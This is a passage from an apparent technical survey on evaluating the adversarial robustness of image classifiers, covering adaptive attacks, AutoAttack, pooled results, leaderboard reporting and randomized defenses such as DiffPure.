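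Tramèr and colleagues instead chose one wrong class at a time and maximized its score minus the highest score among the other classes. Once the chosen class was ahead, the attack kept raising that class's score to avoid rejection. With 100 PGD steps for each chosen class, robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, at a threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary inputs.

They say they stopped at 37% because the defense is simple and shows no signs of masking, and because doubling the iterations and using 10 restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more point. They acknowledge that this evidence is empirical. Running more steps is a weak check on its own, since PGD on the diverse ensemble also stopped improving at 10%, but it is more convincing when the attack's objective matches success.

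Another defense shows that even quite different attacks can share a weakness. It adds random noise to an input and rejects the input if the model's scores shift too much. PGD pushes the model to unusually high confidence in the wrong class, and this confidence drops sharply under noise. Minimum-change attacks stop close to the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the model's answer. The detector can therefore catch both, and pooling them doesn't help because neither is designed to produce inputs that resemble ordinary ones.

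The tailored attack picks an unaltered image from another class and changes the input until the model's raw scores match the scores for that image. Let z(x′) be the scores for the altered input and z(xₜ) the scores for the chosen image. The attack minimizes:

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

This attack always fooled the classifier. The original paper claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks, but the detector caught only 17% of this attack's inputs with one noise source and 10% with ten. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over random noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, lower than the rate at which the defense rejects ordinary images.

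### Searching for a suitable attack automatically

Tramèr and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Software can still search through many known strategies. One such search builds a sequence of three attacks for a given defense from eight algorithms, including APGD, FAB and two query-based attacks, Square Attack and NES. It also chooses each attack's settings and one of five losses, most of which have several versions.

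The search can also change the network that the attack uses to compute gradients. It can remove a layer that obstructs them, or keep the layer when computing the output and replace it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. This replacement is a standard technique called BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). For example, if a layer only cleans up the image slightly, the attack can compute the gradient as if the layer returned the image unchanged.

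For each attack in the sequence, the search tries 64 candidates on 100 images, using earlier scores to choose what to try next. It then retests the best 16 on 200 images and continues narrowing the list. Because each image has a time limit, the whole search takes at most a third longer than the maximum time for running the three chosen attacks on 10,000 images.

On eight defenses, the average robust accuracy was 12.87% under AutoAttack and 9.96% under the searched attacks. Two models account for about four fifths of the difference. One gives random outputs and fell from 22.30% to 12.14%, and the other obscures its gradients and fell from 19.82% to 11.11%. On the most robust of the eight, the difference was 0.09 points. The search is therefore most useful on defenses for which the standard attack settings are poorly suited.

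Tuning accounts for some of the benefit. In a separate test that kept the library's own loss, better PGD settings lowered one defense's robust accuracy from 35.0% to 17.3%. The chosen settings typically used more and larger steps, as did the manual attack on the diverse ensemble.

The search's limit of half a second per image rules out slow attacks such as NES, which was chosen for one gradient-obscuring model when the limit was 30 seconds. None of the attacks uses information about a detector, so the search can only favour those that happen to get past it. Such a search widens the pool and tunes the attacks in it, but somebody who has studied the defense still has to supply any objective missing from the pool, such as the two-stage one for the class detectors.

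### Comparing attacks with exact answers

For small networks, a verifier can determine whether any permitted change to an input makes the network misclassify it. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can find the worst permitted input exactly. The verifier has to cover every pattern of on and off units that the permitted changes can produce.

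Suppose a model has one input, x = 0, which an attacker may move anywhere between −1 and 1. The correct class always scores 1, and the wrong class scores 4 · max(0, x − 0.6). Both scores are constant up to x = 0.6, so any loss computed from them has zero gradient at the original input. Every gradient-based attack that starts there fails, no matter how many the evaluator pools. A random start has a 20% chance of landing on the slope beyond 0.6, and the chance that at least one of five random starts does so is 67%.

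A verifier checks the two cases separately. With the unit off, the correct class leads by 1. With the unit on, its lead is 1 − 4(x − 0.6), which falls to −0.6 at x = 1. The input is therefore breakable, and the verifier finds this without following a gradient. Larger networks are harder to verify because 30 units that can each be on or off allow about a billion patterns. Solvers can rule out many patterns at once, but exact methods still cannot handle large networks.

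Certified bounds are cheaper because they don't decide every case. For Croce and Hein's provably trained MNIST network, the bound of 93.32% limits how much each attack can have missed:

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy | Distance above the certified bound |
|---|---|---|
| Originally reported | 96.38% | 3.06 points |
| FAB-T | 96.84% | 3.52 points |
| APGD-CE | 95.32% | 2.00 points |
| APGD-T | 94.88% | 1.56 points |
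| Square Attack | 93.97% | 0.65 points |
| All four pooled | 93.96% | 0.64 points |

Each distance is the most the attack could have missed, since the true value may be higher than the certified bound. The original evaluation missed at least 2.42 points, because the pool broke that many more images.

A measured accuracy of zero is exact because accuracy can't be any lower, so the original paper on the diverse ensemble overestimated its robustness by the full 48.4 points at a budget of 0.01. For the adversarially trained k-winners-take-all network, the overestimate was at least 49.84 points.

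These cases are opposite extremes. The MNIST network was built to make proofs possible, while the two defenses prevented the attacks in their original evaluations from finding their weaknesses. Ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks usually have no useful certified bound at 8/255. Later ensembles improved only slightly on AutoAttack for these networks, which is encouraging, but the newer attacks rely on many of the same gradients and losses.

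### What a fixed ensemble can establish

Scionis and colleagues criticize AutoAttack for giving no indication of how close its result is to the worst case. Their optimality score compares an ensemble only with the attack frontier, so an ensemble can score nearly 100% even when the whole pool misses an easy attack. They acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box, gradient-based attacks, so it does not faithfully evaluate defenses that obscure gradients or contain non-differentiable parts.

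AutoAttack is safer in this respect because it includes Square Attack, which is black-box. Scionis and colleagues note that their pool could also include black-box attacks, since their method needs only the smallest successful change to each input. They would have to generalize the query, their unit of computation.

Croce and Hein can reply that they proposed AutoAttack only as a minimum test. Its results on defenses that are also among the thirteen support this modest claim, since it exposed the diverse ensemble, k-winners-take-all and the defense with the modified training loss. The test can show that a defense is weak using little compute, without anyone having to study how the defense works.

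A defense that passes still needs to be tested with an attack designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the complete defense, including any image preprocessing, and identifying the parts that matter most. The evaluator should then check that increasing the objective brings the attack closer to success, and try a different optimizer if the gradients are unreliable. Any adversarial examples found this way should be added to the pool.

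## Reporting and comparing pooled results

After running a standard ensemble and an attack designed for the defense, an evaluator has a table with one row per input and one column per attack. Most papers print only a few totals from it. Which totals they print determines whether readers can check the result, compare it with another defense's, and add new attacks later.

### What a results table should hold

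Pooled robust accuracy should be the main reported result, because it is the lowest upper bound on true robust accuracy that the evaluator's attacks provide. Clean accuracy should be reported with it, since a defense can be hard to fool and still be of little use. RobustBench lists a provably trained CIFAR-10 network with 32.64% robust accuracy and 44.73% clean accuracy, so it gets more than half of the unaltered images wrong. Carlini and colleagues add that if attacks are rare and errors on altered inputs do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

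Clean accuracy also helps readers interpret success rates. Suppose a paper reports 90% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate. If the success rate covers all inputs, including those the model gets wrong without an attack, robust accuracy is 80%. If it covers only the inputs the model classifies correctly, robust accuracy is 90% × 80% = 72%.

Further columns give the accuracy under each attack, which helps readers spot gradient masking. Carlini and colleagues recommend a shorter table of diverse attacks, each tuned to the defense, over a massive table of similar ones. Attacks without their own column should still count towards the pooled figure.

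The rest of the information can go in the caption or in files published with the paper:

| What to report | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Norm, budget and pixel scale | A change of 0.031 is about 8/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but only about 4/255 if they run from −1 to 1 |
| Each attack's loss, steps, restarts and query limit | Readers can't tell a weak run from a strong one |
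| Which inputs, and how many | Two papers may be scoring different images |
| The result for every input under every attack | Nobody can pool a new attack with the old ones |
| Code and the trained model | Others have to retrain the defense and may get a different model |

Papers often omit these details. *ROBIC* (Maho, Bonnet and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, repeats the common complaint that no two papers report the same statistics for the same attack, model and images. It attributes the differences mostly to attack settings, which papers rarely specify.

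Other researchers need the results for individual inputs to extend the pool. Liu and colleagues give totals for a CIFAR-10 model with 92.23% clean accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 66.58% and AutoAE to 66.53%. The model gets 777 of the 10,000 images wrong without an attack, AutoAttack broke 2,565 more, and AutoAE broke 2,570 more. Pooling the two leaves 66.53% if AutoAE broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and 40.88% if they broke entirely different images. The real figure is almost certainly near 66.53%, but nobody can calculate it from the totals. With a published list of broken images, anyone could pool the two ensembles without running either again, and a researcher with a new attack would only have to run it on the images that the model still classified correctly under both.

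### Comparing defenses tested with different ensembles

Because an extra attack can never raise pooled accuracy, the less thoroughly attacked of two equally robust defenses will tend to look better. Two of the CIFAR-10 models tested by Scionis and colleagues, labelled C4 and C19, show how this can reverse a ranking. Their robust accuracy on 1,000 images, at an ℓ1 budget of 12, was:

| Model | 4,000 queries | 12,000 queries |
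|---|---|---|
| C4 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| C19 | 11.1% | 10.4% |

C19 is ahead of C4 with either ensemble. But a paper that tested C4 with 4,000 queries and copied C19's figure from a test with 12,000 queries would put C4 ahead, with 10.8% to C19's 10.4%.

Carlini and colleagues recommend citing the lowest accuracy that anyone has found for an earlier defense. If its authors claimed 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, new papers should report 80%. This is the right figure for the old defense, but the comparison favors the new one, which has usually faced only its own authors' attacks. Carlini and colleagues estimate that for every ten papers proposing defenses, only one re-evaluates earlier ones. Authors can reduce the imbalance by running the same ensemble on both defenses and designing an additional attack for each.

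Even when both defenses face the same attacks, separate totals can leave the comparison open. Here are invented results for two defenses, on 100 inputs:

| | Survive attack X | Survive attack Y | Broken by both | Survive both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense A | 62 | 50 | 36 | 48 |
| Defense B | 55 | 58 | 30 | 43 |

On A, X breaks 38 inputs and Y breaks 50. Both attacks break 36 of the same inputs, so 52 fall in total. On B, 57 fall, so A is ahead by 48% to 43%. From the first two columns alone, an author could conclude that A is stronger against X and B is stronger against Y, but this is the kind of split verdict that Carlini and colleagues warn against, and here it only describes the attacks.

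### Rejecting a new defense early

Although figures from different ensembles are not comparable in general, a comparison can be valid in one direction. Suppose an evaluator has tested an established defense A with a large ensemble E′, and tests a new defense B with a smaller ensemble E that is part of E′. Write P for pooled robust accuracy. If B already scores lower than A, then:

P(B, E′) ≤ P(B, E) < P(A, E′)

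The first inequality holds because adding attacks can't raise B's accuracy. B would therefore score lower than A on the full ensemble, and the evaluator can stop. If B scores higher than A on the smaller ensemble, the evaluator can't yet tell the final order, because the remaining attacks may still lower B's score. For example, C4's lead over C19 disappeared with the full 12,000 queries.

In the ℓ∞ example from Scionis and colleagues, the candidate is a CIFAR-10 model labelled C9 and the established model is C6. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, C9 had 36.0% accuracy after 4,000 queries, and C6 had 66.7% after 12,000. C9's curve was also below C6's at every other perturbation budget. Both tests have to use the same images and norm.

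The argument ranks only the measured accuracies. To rank the true ones, the evaluator also needs a proven lower bound on A's robust accuracy. In one RobustBench case, the provably trained network with 44.73% clean accuracy has a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, while attacks have reduced the leaderboard's version of bilateral adversarial training to 29.35%. No future attack can reverse that order on these test images at this budget, even though the less robust network has more than twice the clean accuracy.

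### RobustBench in 2026

Running the same ensemble on every model makes a leaderboard's figures comparable. *RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard evaluation and adds outside evaluations with adaptive attacks. RobustBench accepts only models with nonzero gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop inside the model. Its maintainers argue that defenses outside these limits often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust.

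RobustBench originally had a single column for robust accuracy, which listed k-winners-take-all at 18.50%. By April 2026, its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for perturbations of 8/255 had 99 entries, including one undefended model, and two robust accuracy columns. One shows accuracy under AutoAttack. The other shows the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from any evaluation the maintainers have recorded, and the leaderboard ranks models by this figure.

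The two columns agree for 83 entries. For another 11 they differ by at most 0.13 points, in every case because the original paper had added a multi-targeted attack to AutoAttack. The other five differ by more:

| Entry | AutoAttack | Best known | What gave the lower figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of two networks | 70.08% | 69.71% | Adaptive AutoAttack |
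| MeanSparse, on the fourth-ranked model | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
| Neural ODE block, on an older model | 71.28% | 64.20% | Adding attacks transferred from the older model |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse and the neural ODE block are additions to models that were already robust. Under AutoAttack, all three additions seem to help. MeanSparse raises the top-ranked model from 73.71% to 75.28%, and the ODE block raises the older model from 66.58% to 71.28%. By best known accuracy, all three make the base model worse, by 0.61, 2.13 and 2.36 points in table order. The same reversal appears for MeanSparse on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard, where it is 2.11 points ahead of its base model under AutoAttack and 0.41 points behind by best known accuracy. These additions probably interfered with AutoAttack's search more than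 they removed adversarial examples. The 75.28% that Bunzel reported for the most robust model is the AutoAttack accuracy of the MeanSparse model, which ranks second by best known accuracy.

Another column marks AutoAttack results that are potentially unreliable. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, this warning appears to apply only to the neural ODE block and k-winners-take-all, the entries with the largest differences. Neither MeanSparse entry seems to have it, although AutoAttack overestimated their robustness by at least 2.18 and 3.14 points. The column lists 32 entries as "Unknown". The warning is therefore useful when it appears, but its absence is only weak evidence that a tailored attack would do no better.

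The best known column is also incomplete. It shows 66.56% for the model whose robust accuracy AutoAE reduced to 66.53%. For a model trained with extra unlabelled data, it shows 59.53%, although Liu and colleagues had already listed 59.38% from composite attacks. The AutoAttack column is better for comparing models under one fixed test. The best known column gives a tighter upper bound for each model, but some models have received much more attention from attackers than others.

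### Rankings that change with the budget

RobustBench ranks models at one budget per norm. Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's rankings at ten budgets. Across these budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five ranks under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞.

The ranking of two CIFAR-10 models, C19 and C9, depends on the budget. At the standard ℓ2 budget of 0.5, C19 has 70.3% robust accuracy and C9 has 58.9%, but C9 is ahead at larger budgets. To compare models over the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget, Scionis and colleagues take the largest pooled distance that any model achieves on each image, which gives a curve they call the defense frontier. A model's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the frontier. C9 scores 60.4%, slightly ahead of C19 at 59.5%.

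The count of 17 probably overstates how much rankings change among models built for the same purpose. Of the 20 models, four were trained for ℓ2 alone, one for several norms including ℓ2, and 15 for something else. A few images can also change the ranks at budgets where several models have almost the same accuracy.

The area score doesn't require choosing a single budget, but it gives weight to every budget up to the point where the frontier reaches zero, possibly including budgets that no threat model allows. It also depends on which models were used to build the frontier. Scionis and colleagues advise choosing between defenses partly by where along the curve robustness matters for the intended use. An evaluator with a definite threat model should therefore report pooled accuracy at that threat model's budget as the main result, with the full curve beside it.

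### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the images that a model might meet, so the measured accuracy would differ somewhat on another sample. For a pooled accuracy p on n randomly chosen inputs, the usual 95% margin is:

± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

At p = 60%, the margin of error is about 3 points on 1,000 inputs, 1.4 on 5,000 and 1 on 10,000. One of the models that Scionis and colleagues tested seems to be the same network as a RobustBench entry. AutoAttack left it with 51.0% accuracy on their 1,000 images and 49.25% on the leaderboard. The 1.75-point difference between the two subsets is well within the margin, so it isn't evidence about the attacks.

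The margin of error describes how well the result generalizes to other images, but it doesn't account for adversarial inputs that all the attacks missed. An evaluator who tests a million images with a weak ensemble will get a very precise estimate of robust accuracy that may still be much too high.

AutoAE lowers the measured robust accuracy from AutoAttack's 66.58% to 66.53%, a difference of five images out of 10,000. The sampling margin at this accuracy is about 0.9 points, but the direction of the change is certain because both ensembles attacked the same images. The model's true robust accuracy on those images is at most 66.53%. Five is a net difference, since AutoAE doesn't include all of AutoAttack's attacks and may have missed some images that AutoAttack broke.

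Testing two models on the same images also makes the comparison between them more precise. Suppose A has 60% pooled accuracy and B has 58% on 1,000 images. If the evaluator treats these as two independent samples, the margin on the difference is ±4.3 points, so the 2-point lead could easily be chance. Now suppose the results for each image show that 40 images survive only on A, 20 survive only on B, and the two models have the same outcome on the other 940. The difference then depends only on the 60 images where the models disagree, and its margin is:

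± 1.96 · √( 40 + 20 − (40 − 20)² / 1,000 ) / 1,000, or about ±1.5 points

A's 2-point lead is larger than this margin, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers can do this calculation only if the authors publish per-image results.

### Pooling over several threat models

So far, pooling has combined attacks that follow the same rules, but an evaluator may also want to know how a model does when attackers can follow different rules, such as different norms. There are three ways to combine these results, and they can give very different results. The table uses the accuracies that Scionis and colleagues measured with 12,000 queries. C6 was trained against ℓ∞ attacks and C9 against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

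| | C6 | C9 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, budget 12 | 7.8% | 40.3% |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 62.7% | 58.9% |
| ℓ∞, budget 8/255 | 66.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Lowest | 7.8% | 36.0% |
| Pooled over all three norms | At most 7.8% | At most 36.0% |

The average, like DEEPSEC's scores, assumes an attacker who picks a norm at random. It is sensible if the evaluator knows how often each kind of attack occurs and weights the results accordingly. The lowest figure describes an attacker who can use any norm but must use the same one on every image. Pooling over all three describes an attacker who can choose a different norm for each image. The totals give only an upper limit for the pooled figure, because they don't show whether attacks in different norms break the same images.

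C6 and C9 have almost the same average, but C9's lowest figure is much higher. Rejecting C9 early was therefore correct for the ℓ∞ threat model but would have been a mistake for an evaluator who also cared about ℓ1.

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tests 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides the usual norm-bounded attacks, these include colour shifts, small movements of pixels and elastic distortions. Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues express a model's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the accuracy of a small reference network trained against that attack. For example, a model with 30% accuracy under an attack where the reference has 60% scores 50. If it has 1% under another attack where the reference has 50%, it scores 2. Its average over the two attacks is 26 and its worst-case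 score is 2.

The best average score over all 180 combinations was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was 3.30. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, every model had at most 3.3% accuracy under some attack, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. The models with the three best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score and had the three lowest clean accuracies of the 16 models.

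The worst-case score is the lowest of the 180 ratios, each calculated over the whole test set, so it corresponds to the lowest figure in the table above, not to a pooled accuracy. An attacker who could choose the type of attack for each image might do better. Dai and colleagues pool per image only within a threat model. For example, they count an image as broken if either of two attacks based on a perceptual distance succeeds.

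Threat models can also differ in what the attacker knows. Maho and colleagues score white-box and black-box attacks separately by the size of change that halves a model's accuracy, measured as a root-mean-square change on the 0 to 255 scale. For an ordinary ImageNet network, this was 0.10 for a white-box attacker and 2.77 for a black-box one, and for an adversarially trained network it was 2.56 and 9.88. Pooling the two kinds of attack gives an estimate for the white-box attacker, who can use both. Measuring robustness to black-box attackers requires a separate figure that pools only the attacks available to them.

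## Defenses that behave randomly

The pooling rule relies on the model being deterministic. A randomized defense can give different answers to the same input, so one wrong answer shows only that it sometimes fails on that input.

Some randomized defenses, such as randomized smoothing, add random noise to many copies of an image, classify each copy and return the most common label. Purification defenses add noise to the image and then remove it with a generative model, which has learned what ordinary images look like. Ideally, this also removes the attacker's changes. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise in many small steps.

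### Failing on one run and failing at least once

Take an input with correct label y and one permitted altered version of it, x′. Let p(x′) be the probability that the model misclassifies x′ on a fresh run, meaning a run with newly drawn noise. An evaluator can estimate p(x′) by running the model on x′ many times and counting the errors. An attacker with a single attempt wants the version with the highest failure rate:

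p* = max over x′ of p(x′)

p* is either 0 or 1 for a deterministic model but can be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a randomized one. True robust accuracy is then the average of 1 − p* over the inputs.

An attacker who can submit x′ repeatedly needs only one success. If each run draws its noise independently, the model survives all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is:

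any-of-N success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

| Failure rate on one run | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Calculating any-of-N success requires the failure rate for each input, not just the average over the test set. Suppose one model fails 10% of the time on every input, and another always fails on 10% of the inputs and never on the rest. Both have 90% accuracy on a single run. After 20 attempts per input, the first model's accuracy is about 12%, while the second model's is still 90%. Each cell of the input-by-attack table should therefore hold a failure count and a number of runs instead of a 0 or a 1.

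### The bias from scoring each attack once

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 attacks on one input to a randomized model, and each attack returns a different altered version that fools the model 10% of the time. No permitted version does better. If the evaluator tests each version once and counts the input as broken when any succeeds, the chance of marking it broken is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Over many such inputs, pooled accuracy would be about 12%, although an attacker with one attempt per input would leave accuracy at 90%.

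With one-draw pooling, pooled accuracy is no longer guaranteed to stay at or above true robust accuracy, because an attack that succeeds by luck counts as much as one that succeeds every time. The 88% is the correct probability of at least one success in 20 attempts, but it should not be reported as the success rate of an attacker who gets one attempt.

A single attack can have the same bias. PGD produces a new altered image at every step, and many implementations stop at the first one that fools the model. If each of 200 images has a 1% chance of fooling a randomized model, the attack will "succeed" 87% of the time.

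Goodfellow's remedy, choosing the candidate with the best average over m runs of the model, makes the choice more reliable, but the chosen candidate's average still overstates its failure rate, because the evaluator picked it partly for its luck. In the example with 20 candidates that each fail 10% of the time, the results would be, on average:

| Runs per candidate | Failure rate of the chosen candidate on those runs | Failure rate on new runs |
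|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 10% |
| 20 | 24% | 10% |
| 100 | 16% | 10% |

More runs reduce the bias slowly. New runs remove it completely, so the evaluator should choose and score separately:

1. Collect the candidates from all the attacks, and include the unaltered input.
2. Run the model m times on each candidate and choose the one with the most errors.
3. Run the model on the chosen candidate again, with new noise, and report the failure rate from these runs only.

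The runs in step 3 had no influence on which candidate was chosen, so on average they give that candidate's actual failure rate, which can't exceed p*. Apart from sampling error, the resulting accuracy is again an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If m is small, the evaluator may choose a candidate that succeeded by chance over a better one, which makes the defense look more robust than it is, as any weak attack does. More runs in step 2 reduce this error.

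### Resubmitting unaltered inputs

A randomized model can also misclassify an unaltered input, and an attacker who resubmits it often enough will eventually see an error. An evaluator who reports any-of-N success should therefore submit the unaltered input N times as well. Suppose a model gets an unaltered image wrong 2% of the time and the attacked version wrong 10% of the time. After 20 attempts, the chances of at least one error are 33% and 88%, so the attack adds 55 points. After 100 attempts, they are 87% and almost 100%, so resubmitting the unaltered image would produce most of the attacker's success.

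The control needs as many attempts as the attack had in total. If an evaluator tries 20 candidates five times each, they should also submit the unaltered input 100 times for a fair comparison. Clean accuracy usually comes from a single run per image, so using it as the baseline would credit the attack with errors the model makes without it.

### When noise weakens the attack

Randomness can also make a defense look stronger than it is by disrupting the attacker's search. Each gradient PGD computes depends on the noise drawn for that run, so the next run may give a gradient that points in a different direction. A 2018 defense applied random transformations to each image before classifying it, and its paper claimed that this helped especially against multi-step attacks. A later attack overcame the defense by applying the same kinds of random transformations during its search.

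The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which maximizes the average loss over the model's randomness. At each step, the attacker draws m noise samples r₁ … rₘ, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average:

g = (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇L(f(x′; rⱼ), y)

The error in this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. For ℓ∞ attacks, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel value. Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample has the right sign 58% of the time, the average of 20 samples 81% of the time, and the average of 100 samples 98% of the time.

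Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, a different team from the one behind AutoAE, measured the effect on four purification defenses for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They ran PGD for 20 steps, with either one gradient sample per step or ten:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | 1 gradient sample | 10 gradient samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 89.26% | 69.04% | 55.96% |
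| GDMP | 91.80% | 53.13% | 40.97% |
| Purification with the DDPM sampler | 85.94% | 60.25% | 47.27% |
| Purification with the DDIM sampler | 88.38% | 54.59% | 42.19% |

The extra samples lowered accuracy by 12 to 13 points on every defense. Since the number of steps stayed the same, the drop comes only from better gradient estimates.

### How AutoAttack treats randomized models

AutoAttack's standard version assumes that the model is deterministic. For randomized defenses, Croce and Hein changed three of its components:

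- Both versions of APGD average 20 gradients at every step and run once, without target classes.
- Square Attack accepts a change only if it lowers its loss on average over 20 runs of the model. This takes more time, so they cut it from 5,000 iterations to 1,000.
- They left out FAB, because noise easily undoes its minimum-change results.

They tested this version on randomized CIFAR-10 defenses from three papers, in nine settings. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven. APGD-CE was the strongest single attack in every setting. Square Attack did much worse than it does on ordinary adversarially trained models. Against one ensemble of noisy networks, it left 78.61% of images correctly classified, compared with 48.81% for APGD-CE.

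Croce and Hein run each attack's adversarial images through the model five times and, for each image, keep the attack with the highest average misclassification rate. This avoids pooling on single draws, but they describe no separate runs for scoring the chosen attack. If the model misclassifies an image 10% of the time under each of three attacks, the highest of the three five-run averages is expected to be about 21%. In their nine settings, pooled accuracy was 0.43 to 3.8 points below that of the best single attack, with a median of 1.13, compared with 0.02 for their deterministic models. Some of this larger gap may come from choosing attacks that did well by chance, though the untargeted attacks may also differ more in which images they fool than the targeted ones in the standard ensemble.

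AutoAttack has a related problem. Buntender writes in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified copy of the code that accompanies the paper by Liu and colleagues, that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single evaluation and therefore underperforms on models with random outputs. Running the attacks in sequence makes this worse, because later attacks skip images that an earlier one has broken. Suppose the first attack finds a version of an image that fools the model 10% of the time, and the second would find one that fools it 90% of the time. One time in ten, the first version fools the model when it is evaluated, and the second attack never runs on that image.

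This can make the defense look too weak or too strong, depending on what the evaluator does next. If they report the single evaluation, lucky successes lower the measured accuracy. If they run the saved images through the model again, many of the lucky successes disappear, and the measured accuracy is too high because the stronger attack was never run on those examples.

### Wearing a defense down

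Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomness can make a defense weaker. Their attacker submits the same input repeatedly and needs to see only the label each time. They call the resulting advantage the "nag factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. The threat model fits situations where queries cost little and carry no risk, and where a single success is worth a lot.

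They tested randomized smoothing on CIFAR-10 against a deterministic version that uses the same noise for every prediction. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image, split the results into groups of n, and took a majority vote within each group. From these votes they calculated the probability that the defense misclassifies each image, and then how often the defense would survive N attempts. As N grew, the randomized version's accuracy fell steadily, while the fixed-noise version's stayed constant because repeating a deterministic calculation gives the same result. The randomized version was less robust at every group size, including the 100 copies per vote that its designers used.

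Lucas and colleagues do not describe any adversarial change to the test images in this experiment, so it is the control described above, run on its own. It shows how much repetition alone can achieve against smoothing.

Voting makes errors rarer, but an attacker can still find one by submitting the same image repeatedly. Suppose there are two classes and each noisy copy gets the wrong label 40% of the time. A vote of 101 copies is then wrong about 2% of the time, so an attacker who submits the image 100 times has more than an 85% chance of seeing at least one error.

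They also claim to prove a general inequality, (1 − p)^N ≤ q. In the notation used here, (1 − p)^N is the probability that the randomized model survives N attempts on an input, and q is the accuracy of the fixed-noise version on the same input. The inequality doesn't hold for every input. Suppose the randomized model gets an image right 90% of the time. For one in ten choices of fixed noise, the fixed-noise version always gets this image wrong, so q is 0, while the randomized model survives two attempts with probability 81%.

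The inequality does hold on average. If the designer picks the fixed noise at random, q is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1 − p, which is never less than (1 − p)^N. Over thousands of inputs, the lucky and unlucky ones should roughly balance out, as they did in the smoothing experiment. Fixing the noise therefore protects the defense as a whole against repetition, but some inputs are then always misclassified, even though the randomized version would often have classified them correctly.

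### Fixed noise against an optimizing attacker

An attacker who optimizes the image, rather than resubmitting it, can exploit fixed noise because the model's gradients no longer vary. Lucas and colleagues tested this by running PGD against randomized and fixed-noise versions of three defenses. Randomized smoothing had about the same accuracy in both versions once it used five or more noisy copies. An energy-based defense, which adds noise and then refines the image, was almost unaffected.

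The results for DiffPure were less clear. Lucas and colleagues cycled through a fixed list of noise patterns and attacked the model with APGD:

| Noise patterns | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| Random | 88% |

Three patterns already gave the same result as full randomness. Since 67 is 76% of 88, they conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from deterministic noise removal, and that randomness mainly makes defenses harder to evaluate.

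Another reading is that the randomness was hindering the attack. Going from one pattern to two hardly changes how DiffPure cleans an image, yet it raised accuracy by 16 points. Later attacks that averaged gradients reduced the randomized DiffPure's accuracy to between 46% and 51%, so the 88% measured with APGD was around 40 points too high. The 76% therefore compares two results from an attack that was performing badly, and is weak evidence of where the robustness comes from.

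Liu and colleagues tested the rival explanation by giving the attacker the exact noise used in the evaluation, a realistic threat model if the attacker can learn the seed of the model's random number generator. The DDIM version of DiffPure, which draws noise only at the start, lost almost all of its robustness once the attacker knew that noise. The DDPM version, which also adds noise at every cleaning step, kept a large part of its robustness when the attacker knew only the starting noise, but lost most of it when the attacker knew all of the noise. Liu and colleagues conclude that purification has little ability to remove adversarial changes, and that its robustness comes mainly from randomness that keeps attackers from the most effective direction.

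This conflicts with the 67% that Lucas and colleagues measured with one fixed pattern. They describe the starting noise as DiffPure's only random component, but the original DiffPure also adds noise during cleaning, as the DDPM version does. If their reset covered only the starting noise, the "deterministic" version was still partly random. They also used DiffPure's published code, whose method for computing gradients was later found to be unreliable. Either explanation would support Liu and colleagues' interpretation, although their experiment used smaller diffusion models than the original DiffPure.

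Robustness that depends on the attacker not knowing the noise can still be real. Suppose a model picks one of two noise patterns at random, and each pattern has an adversarial image that works only with that pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern always succeeds, and one who doesn't succeeds half the time. No better search would help the second attacker, so this is not gradient masking. In general:

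max over x′ of [ average over noise ] ≤ average over noise of [ max over x′ ]

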